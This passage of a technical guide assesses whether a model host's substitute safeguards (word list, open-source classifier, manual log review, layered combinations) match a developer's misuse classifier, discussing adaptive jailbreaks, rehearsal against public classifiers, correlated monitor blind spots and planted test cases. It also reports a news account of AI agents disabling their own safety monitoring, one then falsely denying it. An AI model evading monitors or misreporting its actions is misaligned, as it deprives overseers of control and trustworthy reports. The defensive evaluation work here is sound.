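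A person or model other than the filter has to judge whether an attack succeeded. Abdulkadir used the same open classifier to block replies and to score the results, and acknowledges that the filter and the scoring would therefore miss the same things. With the filter on, the measured success rate of 50 jailbreak prompts fell only from 98% to 90%. The 90% is probably too high. The "mild" filter should have replaced most of the replies that the classifier labeled harmful with a standard refusal, so the classifier was apparently scoring many refusals as harmful because of the prompts beside them. Such a test can make a filter look worse than it is, or better if the classifier misses the same harmful replies both times. The host should have people or a different model grade the replies, and people should check a sample of the grades.

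Finally, testers must be able to change their attacks after seeing what the filter blocks. Wang and colleagues included an automated attack that adapts over several turns of conversation. It succeeded against the unguarded model 91% of the time, and at least that often against 11 of the 13 guardrail set-ups. The best set-up cut its success to 64%, but also refused 8.3% of ordinary prompts, more than any other. Several of the guardrails that failed against the adaptive attack had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks.

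Adaptation is a particular problem for open-source classifiers because an attacker can download the same one, test attempts on a private copy as often as they like, and send the host only what passed. The specification's rule that suspends an account after three detections would rarely affect such an attacker. Testers should therefore have a copy of the public classifier, as a real attacker would, while the host keeps its threshold secret.

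The host can make rehearsal less useful by retraining the classifier on private examples, which a commercial service might not allow. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests, each worded at three levels of bluntness. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it then caught 89% of the indirect requests that the model would answer, up from 24%. But it also flagged 9% of a set of harmless questions containing violent words, such as how to "kill" a computer program, up from 0.4%. When Karne tried the usual remedy, adding more harmless examples that resembled harmful ones, the classifier lost all its gains on outside benchmarks. A retrained classifier is thus a new control, so the host has to set its threshold again and test it on attacks that weren't used in the retraining.

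## Judging manual log review as a substitute

If the host relied on its four reviewers instead of a filter, it could not meet the specification's requirement to act before the answer is complete. Log review is a detective control, so this holds however skilled the reviewers are.

Manual log review can match a preventive control only where the harm is slow or reversible. If a user has the model write fake product reviews, staff who notice the next day can close the account, and the shops can delete the reviews. Help with a weapon is irreversible but may be slow. An attacker who needs 60 answers and gets two a day will have only ten if the host bans them after five days. Other misuse is over before reviewers can stop it. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, point out that nobody can recall stolen data, and they give a monitor no credit if its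 first flag comes after an AI agent has completed the harm. An assessor could apply the same rule to the host's reviewers.

### What a 1% sample finds

Suppose the reviewers pick conversations at random and recognise 80% of the harmful ones they read. They read 1% of all conversations, so they find 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.8% of the harmful ones. They would find about six of the roughly 730 harmful conversations a year, while the developer's classifier would stop about 690.

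The reviewers do better against persistent users, who give them more chances. If they read a share *s* of conversations and recognise a share *a* of the harmful ones they read, their chance of finding a user with *k* harmful conversations is

1 − (1 − *sa*)<sup>*k*</sup>

For a user with 50 harmful conversations, this is 1 − 0.992<sup>50</sup>, or about 33%. For a user with five, it is 4%. The table shows how these figures change with sample size and reviewer skill.

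| Conversations read | Harmful ones recognised when read | Reviewers needed | Harmful conversations found | Chance of finding a user with 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 4 | 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 80% | 4 | 0.8% | 33% |
| 7.5% | 80% | 30 | 6% | 95% |
| All | 80% | 400 | 80% | Over 99.9% |

Thirty reviewers would find most persistent users but still miss 94% of harmful conversations. Even 400 reviewers who read everything would catch less than the classifier's 95%.

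Delay lowers the chance of finding an attacker in time. Suppose the attacker who needs 60 answers gets each one from a separate conversation. If reviewers read each day's 1% sample immediately, they have about a 38% chance of finding one of these conversations before the attacker gets the last answer. A week's backlog cuts that to 31%, and a month's backlog cuts it to zero. Long delays used to be normal in computer security. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Effective Daily Log Monitoring* (2016) noted that organisations took weeks or months on average to detect a break-in.

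### Repeated attempts

Comparing 0.8% with 95% understates the value of log review against users who try repeatedly. If a filter stops 95% of independent attempts, a user who tries 50 times still has about a 92% chance of getting at least one through. A filter that only blocks messages leaves that user free to continue, whereas a reviewer who finds one of the 50 conversations can read the rest of the account's history, recognise the pattern and ban the user.

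This advantage is smaller than it looks. The filter lets through an average of 2.5 of the 50 attempts. Under review alone, the user gets an average of about 41 answers, even if the host bans them as soon as a reviewer could recognise a harmful conversation. The developer's classifier also suspends accounts after three detections, which cuts the user's chance of getting at least one answer from 92% to 14% per account. The case for review is therefore much weaker against this classifier than against a filter that doesn't count detections.

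Real attempts are also unlikely to be independent. Once an attacker finds a disguise that works, they will probably reuse it, and the filter may then miss every attempt without recording anything unusual. But the conversations are still in the logs, so if a reviewer finds one, the host can search for other accounts that used the same disguise.

Failed attempts can reveal an attacker too. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for near-duplicates of refused requests, because a run of them suggests that someone is rewording a jailbreak until it works. A reviewer who sees one conversation at a time cannot spot this pattern, so the host should show reviewers the account's whole history.

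### Why people miss rare targets

The 80% figure is an assumption and is probably too high. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, each reviewer reads a harmful one about once every 200 days.

People are more likely to miss targets that rarely appear, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment in which participants missed 7% of targets when targets appeared 50% of the time, 16% when they appeared 10% of the time, and 30% when they appeared 1% of the time.

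Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that people can distinguish rare targets about as well as common ones but need more evidence before reporting a rare one. There was no sign that professionals were less affected than novices. Likewise, according to *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, mammogram readers missed cancers at 1% prevalence that they found at 50%.

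Most of these experiments used images, while the host's reviewers read text. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger effect when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. Reviewers seldom get such feedback at work, so laboratory studies may overstate the problem. But harmful conversations at the host are a thousand times rarer than the rarest targets in the first experiment. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites workplace miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for airport baggage screeners.

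Some evidence is more favourable to human reviewers. The University of Waterloo's *You're better at spotting malware than you think* reports that people identified malicious software with 75% accuracy, and experts with 81%. With a better display and a list of warning signs, participants detected 80% of the malware. But malware must have been far more common in that experiment than one case in 100,000. The result makes 80% detection plausible for reviewers who regularly see harmful conversations, but the host's reviewers do not.

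Having several people read each conversation may not help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of them on average, and a majority vote of seven students missed more.

Majority voting makes results worse when each reviewer is wrong more often than right. If each reviewer recognises 40% of harmful conversations and they judge independently, a majority of three recognises only 35%. The host would do better to investigate any conversation that at least one reviewer flags, which would raise the figure to 78%. It would also get more false alarms, and three people would have to read every conversation.

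### Fatigue and disagreement

Each of the host's reviewers reads 500 conversations a day, which leaves just under a minute per conversation in an eight-hour shift. Content moderators often have less time and may have to decide in about 10 to 30 seconds, sometimes thousands of times a shift, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*. But a minute is very little time to review a long technical discussion of laboratory methods.

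Security analysts have a similar problem called *alert fatigue*. They receive so many false alerts that they tend to miss real attacks. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites one large operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. Harmful conversations are a tenth as common in the host's traffic.

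Reviewers also disagree about what is dangerous. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had people judge 125 actions by AI agents and measured their agreement at 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Turan then modelled a reviewer who tires as the workload grows. In the model, sending the reviewer more cases improves safety up to a point and then reduces it, and an attacker can exploit this by flooding the reviewer with cases. Nobody has yet confirmed this result with real reviewers, but a host can test its own reviewers for fatigue by comparing their detection rates early and late in a shift.

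Repetition may also affect judgement. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* reports that moderators rated headlines they had seen before as more accurate, whether or not they were true. A reviewer who keeps reading the same cover story about vaccine research might start to believe it.

### The payment-card rule on automated review

Payment-card companies can no longer rely on people alone to read their logs. Requirement 10.4.1.1 of PCI DSS, mandatory since 31 March 2025, calls for automated review of audit logs, which record who did what on a system. The PCI Security Standards Council explains that manual review is difficult even for one or two systems because of the amount of log data they generate. Companies must review their most important logs at least once a day. Software can select suspicious events, but the company still has to investigate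 them.

The requirement's objective is to identify suspicious activity through a "repeatable and consistent mechanism". A reasonable reading is that a repeatable review gives the same result when rerun on the same logs, and a consistent one applies the same criteria regardless of when it is done. An assessor can test the software for both by rerunning it on last month's logs. The host's manual review would do badly on such a test because a second random sample would contain different conversations, and two reviewers might disagree about the same conversation.

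The host could meet this objective by running its word list over the stored conversations every night, so a review can meet it without being effective. Payment-card logs also consist largely of events such as logins and account changes, which software can compare with a baseline of normal activity, but to judge a conversation, software has to interpret what it means.

### Using AI to read the logs

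Language models can now do much of this reading. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide from the AI Security Institute and CAISI, describes semi-automated analysis of AI system logs. It uses Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for building scanners that search large numbers of logs for a particular behaviour.

Automated log-review tools can find problems that people have overlooked. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used language models to search the logs of AI agents and found that an agent supplied with a well-known benchmark had some of the benchmark's own examples in its instructions. The researchers validated the tool by reading a sample of the logs it had flagged, which measures its precision but not its miss rate.

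AI can also connect separate conversations. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tested a method that summarises individual interactions and then combines the summaries into a report on the overall pattern of use. The method detected more misuse than having the monitor reason step by step, and the improvement was larger for the newer of two models.

An AI reviewer that does well on short conversations can fail on long ones. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two of seven monitors were near-perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones. The host should therefore test an AI reviewer on conversations as long as its customers' longest.

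The host also can't assume that people will catch the AI's mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, gave 12 people a redesigned display of an AI agent's work. Participants found errors faster than with the old display, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. A study this small could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. Still, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a similar finding from 36 people overseeing a coding agent, who were confident while missing defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults. If the host gives its reviewers AI summaries, it should measure whether they find more harmful conversations, not just whether they work faster.

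### Reading the riskiest conversations first

Software can also rank conversations so that reviewers spend their time on the most suspicious ones. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of ranking on eight sets of security alerts. The software gave an alert a higher score if it was severe, rare or irregular, or if the same computer or user had recently set off many alerts or several different kinds. The combined scores reached an average AUROC (the chance that a real attack outranks a false alarm) of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for severity alone and 0.5 for no ranking.

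The host needs to know what share of harmful conversations would fall in the 1% that its reviewers can read, and AUROC does not give that directly. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless conversations follow bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 0.92 would then put about 37% of harmful conversations in the top 1%, and reviewers would find 29% of all harmful conversations, compared with 0.8% under random sampling. With an AUROC of 0.72, they would find about 5%. Ranking therefore greatly improves on random sampling, but even with the better ranking, reviewers would catch far fewer harmful conversations than the classifier does.

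Ranking also makes it practical to hold the riskiest answers until a reviewer approves them, which would make review a preventive control for those conversations. However, nearly all of the customers who had to wait would be harmless, and the host would need reviewers on duty day and night.

A ranked review misses attackers who keep their scores low, much as the audit precision test misses errors below the controller's threshold. The host could also read a random sample of the remaining conversations, but 200 a day would include a harmful one only about every 500 days, so it needs a faster way to find out what its review misses.

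### Planted test cases

Airports test their baggage screeners with software that adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags and tells screeners when they have spotted one, as Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take more training.

The host could have an outside tester write harmful conversations and slip them into the reviewers' queue. With 400 in a month, or about 13 a day, the tester could measure a detection rate of 80% to within about four percentage points. The planted cases would take up less than 1% of the reviewers' reading.

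This would measure only how well reviewers judge what they read. To measure the whole process, the tester should also plant conversations in ordinary traffic before the host selects which ones to review. If the host samples 1% at random, its reviewers will find about three of every 400 planted conversations. The tester should compare that result with the classifier's 95% and record how long each discovery took.

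Planted cases can improve reviewers' performance as well as measure it. In an experiment by Becker and colleagues, participants searched for a rare letter and found it more often when the researchers mixed 50 planted targets into 250 ordinary trials. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones. A host that plants only blunt requests may therefore train its reviewers to look for blunt requests.

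Epping and colleagues found a similar benefit on a platform where people label medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images to be labelled, and participants missed fewer of them when half of the feedback images, rather than 20%, were cancerous. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. Planting can also change how carefully people look, so the measured detection rate may not last if the host stops planting cases.

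### Privacy and retention

Reviewers can read only the logs the host keeps. PCI DSS requires companies to keep audit logs for at least 12 months, with the latest three months immediately available, because break-ins often go unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic keeps conversations for only 30 days, but the attackers in the host's specification may work for several months, so a reviewer could not see the whole of such an attack.

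Keeping conversations longer exposes more private material to staff and to anyone who breaks in. PCI DSS lets only people who need logs for their jobs see them, and a host should do at least that. Some customers will not allow any retention. If they account for a fifth of the host's traffic, review can cover at most 80% of it.

Replacing conversations with summaries reduces the exposure but does not remove it. *CanaryBench* (2026) warns that even summaries of groups of conversations can reveal identifying details, and that users who fear this may stop asking sensitive questions. For published summaries, it recommends several layers of redaction, including manual review, and advises against copying passages from the original conversations.

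### Keeping the logs intact

Log review also fails if the logs are incomplete or altered. PCI DSS requires companies to protect log files from changes, promptly copy them to a secure central server or another medium that is hard to modify, and set up alerts for changes to existing entries. The logs must also record when logging starts, stops or pauses, because intruders often turn logging off before they act.

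Monitoring can also fail without an intruder. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which AI agents weakened its internal safety monitoring during routine work, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The agents had treated ordinary instructions as permission to do so, and one then falsely told the user that it had not removed the monitor. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for the behaviour.

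A host that uses AI agents to maintain its software should not rely on an agent's word that logging still works. It should prevent the agents, and most of its staff, from changing the logging system. It can also compare the number of conversations it bills for each day with the number in its logs. If it bills for 200,000 and finds only 160,000 in the logs, its reviewers could not have found anything in the other 40,000.

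## Judging several weaker controls used together

Log review is a weak substitute by itself, but the host could argue that its word list, an open-source classifier and its four reviewers together make one strong control. Security engineers call combining controls in this way *defence in depth*. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the usual argument in numbers. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time. Ten such safeguards would all fail once in ten billion times. The argument depends on the failures being independent, which is often not true of real controls.

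### How many attacks get past both

For any two controls that examine the same attack,

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses what the first missed)

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, the second misses 10% of what got past the first, and together they miss 1%. If the second misses 60% of what got past the first, together they miss 6%. Each filter detects 90% of attacks in both cases, so an assessor can't tell which case applies from those rates alone.

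Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the same relationship in terms of the correlation *ρ* between the two controls' failures. With miss rates *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub>, the share that gets past both is

*m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> + *ρ* √[*m*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *m*<sub>1</sub>) *m*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *m*<sub>2</sub>)]

For the two filters, the joint miss rate is 1% plus 9% times *ρ*, so a rate of 6% corresponds to a correlation *ρ* of about 0.56.

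The host's combination would fail even if its controls' misses were uncorrelated. At the threshold that matches the developer's false-positive rate, the open-source classifier misses 30% of the test attacks. If the word list independently misses 60%, 18% get past both. The reviewers' 1% sample would lower that only to 17.9%, and they would catch those attacks after the fact. The host can allow at most 7%, which is the developer's 5% miss rate plus the 2-point margin.

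To measure the overlap, a tester runs both controls on the same attacks and counts the four possible outcomes. These invented results are for 1,000 attacks:

| | Word list catches | Word list misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier catches | 370 | 330 | 700 |
| Classifier misses | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The word list misses 270 of the 300 attacks that got past the classifier, or 90%. This is plausible because a request disguised well enough to get past the classifier will probably avoid the listed words too. Together the controls catch 73% of attacks, 3 percentage points more than the classifier alone, but the list also adds about 4,000 wrong refusals a day.

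### Overlap between real controls

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often controls that check an AI agent's next action, such as deleting a database, miss the same actions. The test included 560 actions that the controls should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them, and 5.2% got past both. If the judges' misses had been independent, 1.1% would have got past both.

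A set of 174 text-matching rules combined much better with a judge. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but with one of those judges they missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. This supports pairing text-matching rules with a model rather than pairing two models. But nobody in the experiment tried to evade the rules, and Yang could not establish that the rules and judges were independent. On another team's set of risky commands, where every control missed most cases, the misses of the rule-and-judge pairs were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

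Buying the second model from a different company may not help much. In Yang's tests, judges from different vendors overlapped about as much as judges from the same vendor. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation *φ*, the number of independent votes they are worth is

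*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*]

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with an expected number below one if they had been independent. The task did not involve safety, but a host that plans to add more model-based filters should expect them to have a similar tendency to fail on the same items.

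### Why controls miss the same attacks

Shared origins are one cause of correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar errors when they share a developer or base architecture, and when they are more accurate. Two open-source classifiers built from the same base model may therefore be closer to one control than two, especially if their makers also trained them on the same public jailbreaks.

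A shared blind spot can have the same effect even if the controls are otherwise independent. Suppose one attack in ten is in Portuguese, and two filters each miss 2.5% of the English attacks and 77.5% of the Portuguese ones. Each filter misses 10% overall. If they fail independently within each language, 6% of all attacks still get past both, nearly all of them in Portuguese. An attacker who discovers this and writes only in Portuguese gets past both filters 60% of the time. Photographed pages or long documents could create the same gap.

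Staff and procedures can also cause controls to fail together. If the engineers who chose the listed words also write the reviewers' guidelines, a method they have never heard of will be missing from both. If the reviewers read only conversations that the word list flagged, they will miss everything that the list missed.

Some attacks are harder to stop than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on a small open model, with a separate automated attack tailored to each. Leaving out the strongest safeguard, they found that 71% of the correlation between pairs of safeguards disappeared once they accounted for how easily the unprotected model answered each harmful request. Even with no safeguard, the results of two runs of the same attack had a correlation of 0.62. The run with no filter is therefore useful here too, because without it, the difficulty of the requests may look like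 a weakness that two filters share.

### False alarms and escalation

When either of two controls can block a conversation, combining them usually increases false positives. Two filters that each wrongly refuse 1% of harmless traffic will together refuse between 1% and 2% of it, or 1.99% if their errors are independent. Filters that often disagree therefore catch more attacks together but also refuse more harmless users. To keep the total at the developer's 0.1%, the host would have to make each filter less sensitive, which would lower its detection rate, so Xin and colleagues' finding about detection by "at least one filter" is weak support for combining filters.

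A *cascade* avoids most of these refusals by sending suspicious conversations to a control that costs more to run, instead of blocking them. At its default threshold, the host's open-source classifier flags 95% of the attacks and 3% of ordinary traffic, which is about 6,000 ordinary conversations a day. If the host had a larger model check those 6,000 and it wrongly refused one in thirty, the host would refuse 200 harmless conversations a day, as many as the developer does. Anthropic's two-stage system works the same way. Cunningham and colleagues report that its first stage escalated about 5.5% of live traffic, while the whole system refused 0.05%.

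The drawback is that an attack now succeeds if either the classifier fails to flag it or the larger model clears it. If the larger model catches 95% of the attacks it receives, the cascade catches 95% of 95%, or about 90%. To reach the 93% that the host's margin allows, the larger model would have to catch 98% of them. The host could also lower the classifier's threshold, which would send more attacks to the larger model but cost more.

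### The probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a cascade that also lets the control that uses less compute decide clear cases (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). They wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model.

As a language model processes a prompt, it converts each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called activations. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to recognise harmful requests from these numbers. The model already computes the activations, so running the probe adds almost no computation. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best probes need less than one ten-thousandth of the computation required to use a language model as the classifier.

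The selected probe scores stretches of ten tokens and uses the highest score. This matters for long prompts, where a harmful request may be hidden in hundreds of pages of harmless code. A simpler probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks in such prompts, while the selected probe missed 3%.

The cascade has two thresholds, *τ*<sub>1</sub> and *τ*<sub>2</sub>:

- If the probe's score is at or below *τ*<sub>1</sub>, the prompt passes.
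- If the score is at or above *τ*<sub>2</sub>, the system flags the prompt.
- If the score is in between, a language model reads the prompt and decides.

When Gemini 2.5 Flash was the second stage, the two controls had different strengths:

| Test prompts | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
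| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Ordinary coding prompts wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |

Kramár and colleagues combined such rates into one weighted error score, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss. The probe scored 2.64% and Flash 2.04%. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. The best score came from sending 8% of prompts to Flash according to the main text, but about 3% according to an appendix.

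The saving is convincingly large, but the gain in accuracy is less certain. Kramár and colleagues caution that the error bars are wide and overlap for most of the settings they compared. The weighted score also isn't a detection rate, so the cascade could score better overall than Flash alone and still miss more of one kind of attack, because Flash never sees an attack that the probe confidently passes. A host that copied the design would need to measure the cascade's detection rate for each kind of attack at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The researchers' methods also did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

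A cascade improves accuracy only if the second stage is right where the first is wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that this rarely happened when models graded texts against written criteria. The language models repeated 96% of the mistakes that one cheap grader, Jev, made most confidently, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Cascades in that experiment mainly saved money. The language models cost at least 16 times as much as Jev, but the best cascade, which used one of them as its second stage, beat the best single grader by only 2.7 percentage points.

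### Attacking the whole combination

Multiplying or overlapping separate test results can also mislead because controls may interfere with one another. Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards were a classifier, two probes, two filters that looked for odd text, an added instruction to refuse harmful requests, and a method that altered the prompt several times and took a vote. The classifier provided nearly all the protection, cutting the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. With all seven safeguards, the rate was 2%, a difference too small for the experiment to distinguish from chance.

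Without the classifier, the best single safeguard let through 65% of attacks. Separate tests of the six remaining safeguards suggested that 47% of attacks would get past all of them, but when the researchers attacked the combined system, 57% got through. They also combined safeguards into four pairs, and no pair blocked more attacks than its stronger safeguard did alone.

The extra safeguards caused the system to refuse many harmless requests. On harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones, no single safeguard led to a refusal rate above 39%, and the rate predicted by combining their separate results was 60%. With all the safeguards in place, the system refused 83%, including 23 of the 100 prompts that no safeguard had refused by itself. Some of the safeguards changed the prompt or the model's instructions, and together they caused refusals that none of them caused alone.

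The host should therefore treat its combination as a single substitute. The tester should run both the non-inferiority test and the red-team attacks on the assembled system, with the non-inferiority test run at the system's total false-positive rate. The tester also has to decide beforehand what counts as a catch. One of Yang's judges often escalated to human review instead of blocking. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those escalations counted as catches and 9.8% if they did not. The host's four reviewers can read only 2,000 conversations a day, so anything a filter sends them beyond that is not a catch.

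### Which layers count

A long list of safeguards can look impressive even if most of them were already in place. The host might list the model's own refusals, account suspensions, hourly test messages and the word list as four layers that replace the developer's classifier. But the model refuses some requests whichever control is used, and the specification already includes suspensions and test messages, so only the word list is new. Payment security's "above and beyond" rule would exclude the other three for the same reason.

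An existing measure can become weaker when the host changes the control it depends on. For example, if accounts are suspended after three detections, the developer's classifier leaves an attacker a 14% chance of getting an answer per account, while an open-source classifier that catches 70% of attempts leaves a 66% chance.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that everyone recommends layers of controls but nobody says how much a layer adds. A tester can estimate this by switching off one layer at a time and counting how many more attacks succeed. Yang did a similar calculation for groups of three judges, counting requests for review as misses. Depending on the group, the fourth judge caught 0 to 13 of the actions that the other three had let through, while the rules caught 17 to 28.

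A layer's own detection rate is a poor guide to how much it adds to the combination's detection rate. When Yang added rules for cloud services to the rule set, the set's own miss rate fell by at least a fifth, but in combination with any three judges, the larger set caught nothing more than the original. A host might keep such a layer as a backup in case another one fails, but should not count it towards the combination's normal detection rate.

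## Recording the verdict, having it checked and withdrawing it

The host now has results for its word list, the open-source classifier, its reviewers and all three together. It can enter them on the payment-card worksheet and decide what to tell customers. The worksheet has no row for a verdict, so the host should add one and allow only four entries:

- *Equivalent*: the substitute gives the same result as the original on every conversation, as an exact copy would.
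- *Not worse than the margin*: the upper end of the confidence interval for lost detection is below 2 points, false alarms are within their own margin, and the substitute meets the rest of the specification.
- *Not shown*: the interval includes 2 points, the test was void, or nobody has tested something that the specification requires.
- *Not equivalent*: the whole interval is above 2 points, or the substitute clearly fails another part of the specification.

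The vendor's classifier could have received a verdict of "not shown" or "not equivalent", because its interval crossed 2 points in the ordinary calculation but not in the paired one. More testing can settle a "not shown" verdict but would only confirm a "not equivalent" one.

### The completed worksheet

Suppose the developer has refused in writing to license its classifier. The developer's classifier stopped 950 of the 1,000 attacks that the tester used to measure overlap. The tester also planted 400 harmful conversations in ordinary traffic, and the reviewers found three of them.

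| | Keyword filter | Open-source classifier | Log review | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints | Developer will not license its classifier; letter on file | Same | Same | Same |
| Definition | Blocks messages containing any of a few hundred listed terms | Blocks conversations that score above a threshold matched to the developer's false-positive rate | Four staff read a random 1% of conversations and ban users who misuse the model | Filter and classifier both block; staff read 1% |
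| Objective (original: stop sustained help with biological weapons before the answer is complete) | Block listed terms | Block text that resembles known harmful examples | Find misuse afterwards and remove the user | Block what either filter recognises; find some of the rest later |
| Identified risk | Disguised requests, other languages, images | Disguised requests; attackers can practise on a public copy | The user already has the answer; nobody reads 99% of conversations | Requests that get past the classifier usually avoid listed words too |
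| Validation | Stopped 400 of 1,000 attacks; 4,000 wrong refusals a day | Stopped 700 of 1,000; 200 wrong refusals a day | Found 3 of 400 planted conversations, all after the answer | Stopped 730 of 1,000; about 4,200 wrong refusals a day |
| Maintenance | Named engineer updates the list; hourly test messages | Named engineer resets the threshold after each update; hourly test messages | Daily count of logged against billed conversations; planted cases every month | All of these, and a test of the whole system when any part changes |
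| **Verdict** | **Not equivalent**: 52 to 58 points worse | **Not equivalent**: 22 to 28 points worse | **Not equivalent**: acts too late | **Not equivalent**: 19 to 25 points worse |

The word list detects too few attacks and exceeds the host's limit of 300 wrong refusals a day. The open-source classifier stays within that limit but misses six times as many attacks as the original.

The word list adds far more wrong refusals than catches, so if the host had to choose from this table, it would do better to drop the list and keep the classifier. The combination column is the hardest to judge because three controls look like more protection than one.

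A verdict should also state what it covers. If the vendor's classifier passes the paired test and meets the limit on false alarms, the host can write "less than 2 points worse on 2,500 attacks in December 2026". The host should add that nobody has compared how hard each classifier is to evade, since that entry in the specification is still "Unknown".

### Work that the host already had to do

Suppose the host's contract with the developer already requires staff to read 1% of conversations. Under payment security's "above and beyond" rule, the host then cannot count this log review as a substitute for the classifier. Customers were supposed to have both, so counting the review again would credit the host with protection it was already required to provide.

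The host could count extra review. If it hired 26 more reviewers and raised the share of conversations read from 1% to 7.5%, the extra reading would find about 5% of the harmful conversations. It could also count review that the contract requires for a different purpose, such as detecting payment fraud, if staff began checking the same conversations for biological misuse. In both cases, staff would read the conversations after the model had answered, so the extra review could reduce the remaining risk but not change the verdict.

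### What to do when equivalence is not shown

If the verdict is "not shown", the host can run a larger test on fresh attacks, but it needs some other protection until the results arrive. If the verdict is "not equivalent", the host needs that protection for as long as it uses the substitute.

It can *block the subject*, at the cost of about 10,000 biology conversations a day, if tests show that the filter recognises disguised biology.

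It can *use a less capable model*. If it sends only biology questions to the weaker model, it again depends on software to recognise them. Giving every customer the weaker model avoids that dependence, but they then get poorer answers on every subject.

The host can *limit access to vetted users*, such as hospital laboratories. Vetting doesn't strengthen the filter, so the host needs separate evidence about the vetting, as Anthropic's trouble with its contractors shows.

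The host can *delay release*. This makes sense when the gap is expected to close by a known date, for instance if the vendor expects to finish a better classifier in March. The host could also release the model on time to customers who do not need biology, and allow biology use later.

The last option is to *accept the risk openly*. For the open-source classifier, a manager would sign a statement that about 219 harmful conversations a year will get through, compared with about 37 under the developer's classifier. Both figures assume that one conversation in 100,000 is harmful. The manager should have the power to close the service, and should state why the risk is tolerable and when the acceptance ends.

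### Acceptable risk or an honest label

People disagree about whether this last option is a sensible use of judgement or a way to avoid a requirement.

One side holds that total risk is what matters. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that society faces the combined risk from every developer, so the world could become less safe if a careful developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards. In its earlier policy, Anthropic had promised to keep its own models' risk acceptable whatever competitors did. In its Risk Reports, it now also considers whether a model's benefits justify its risks.

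A host could reason the same way. If anyone can download the model and run it without a filter, an attacker the host refuses can go elsewhere. Raising detection from 70% to 95% might then prevent very little harm, and the host might do more good by spending the money on vetting.

Critics distrust a standard that the company can recalculate whenever it becomes inconvenient. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange between Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. Calvin objected that the new policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when Anthropic cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

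For substitute controls, this objection is about who is responsible for the decision. If a manager signs a statement accepting 219 harmful conversations a year, customers and regulators know whom to ask about it. An engineer who writes "equivalent" on a form exposes the company to the same risk without showing that anyone decided to accept it.

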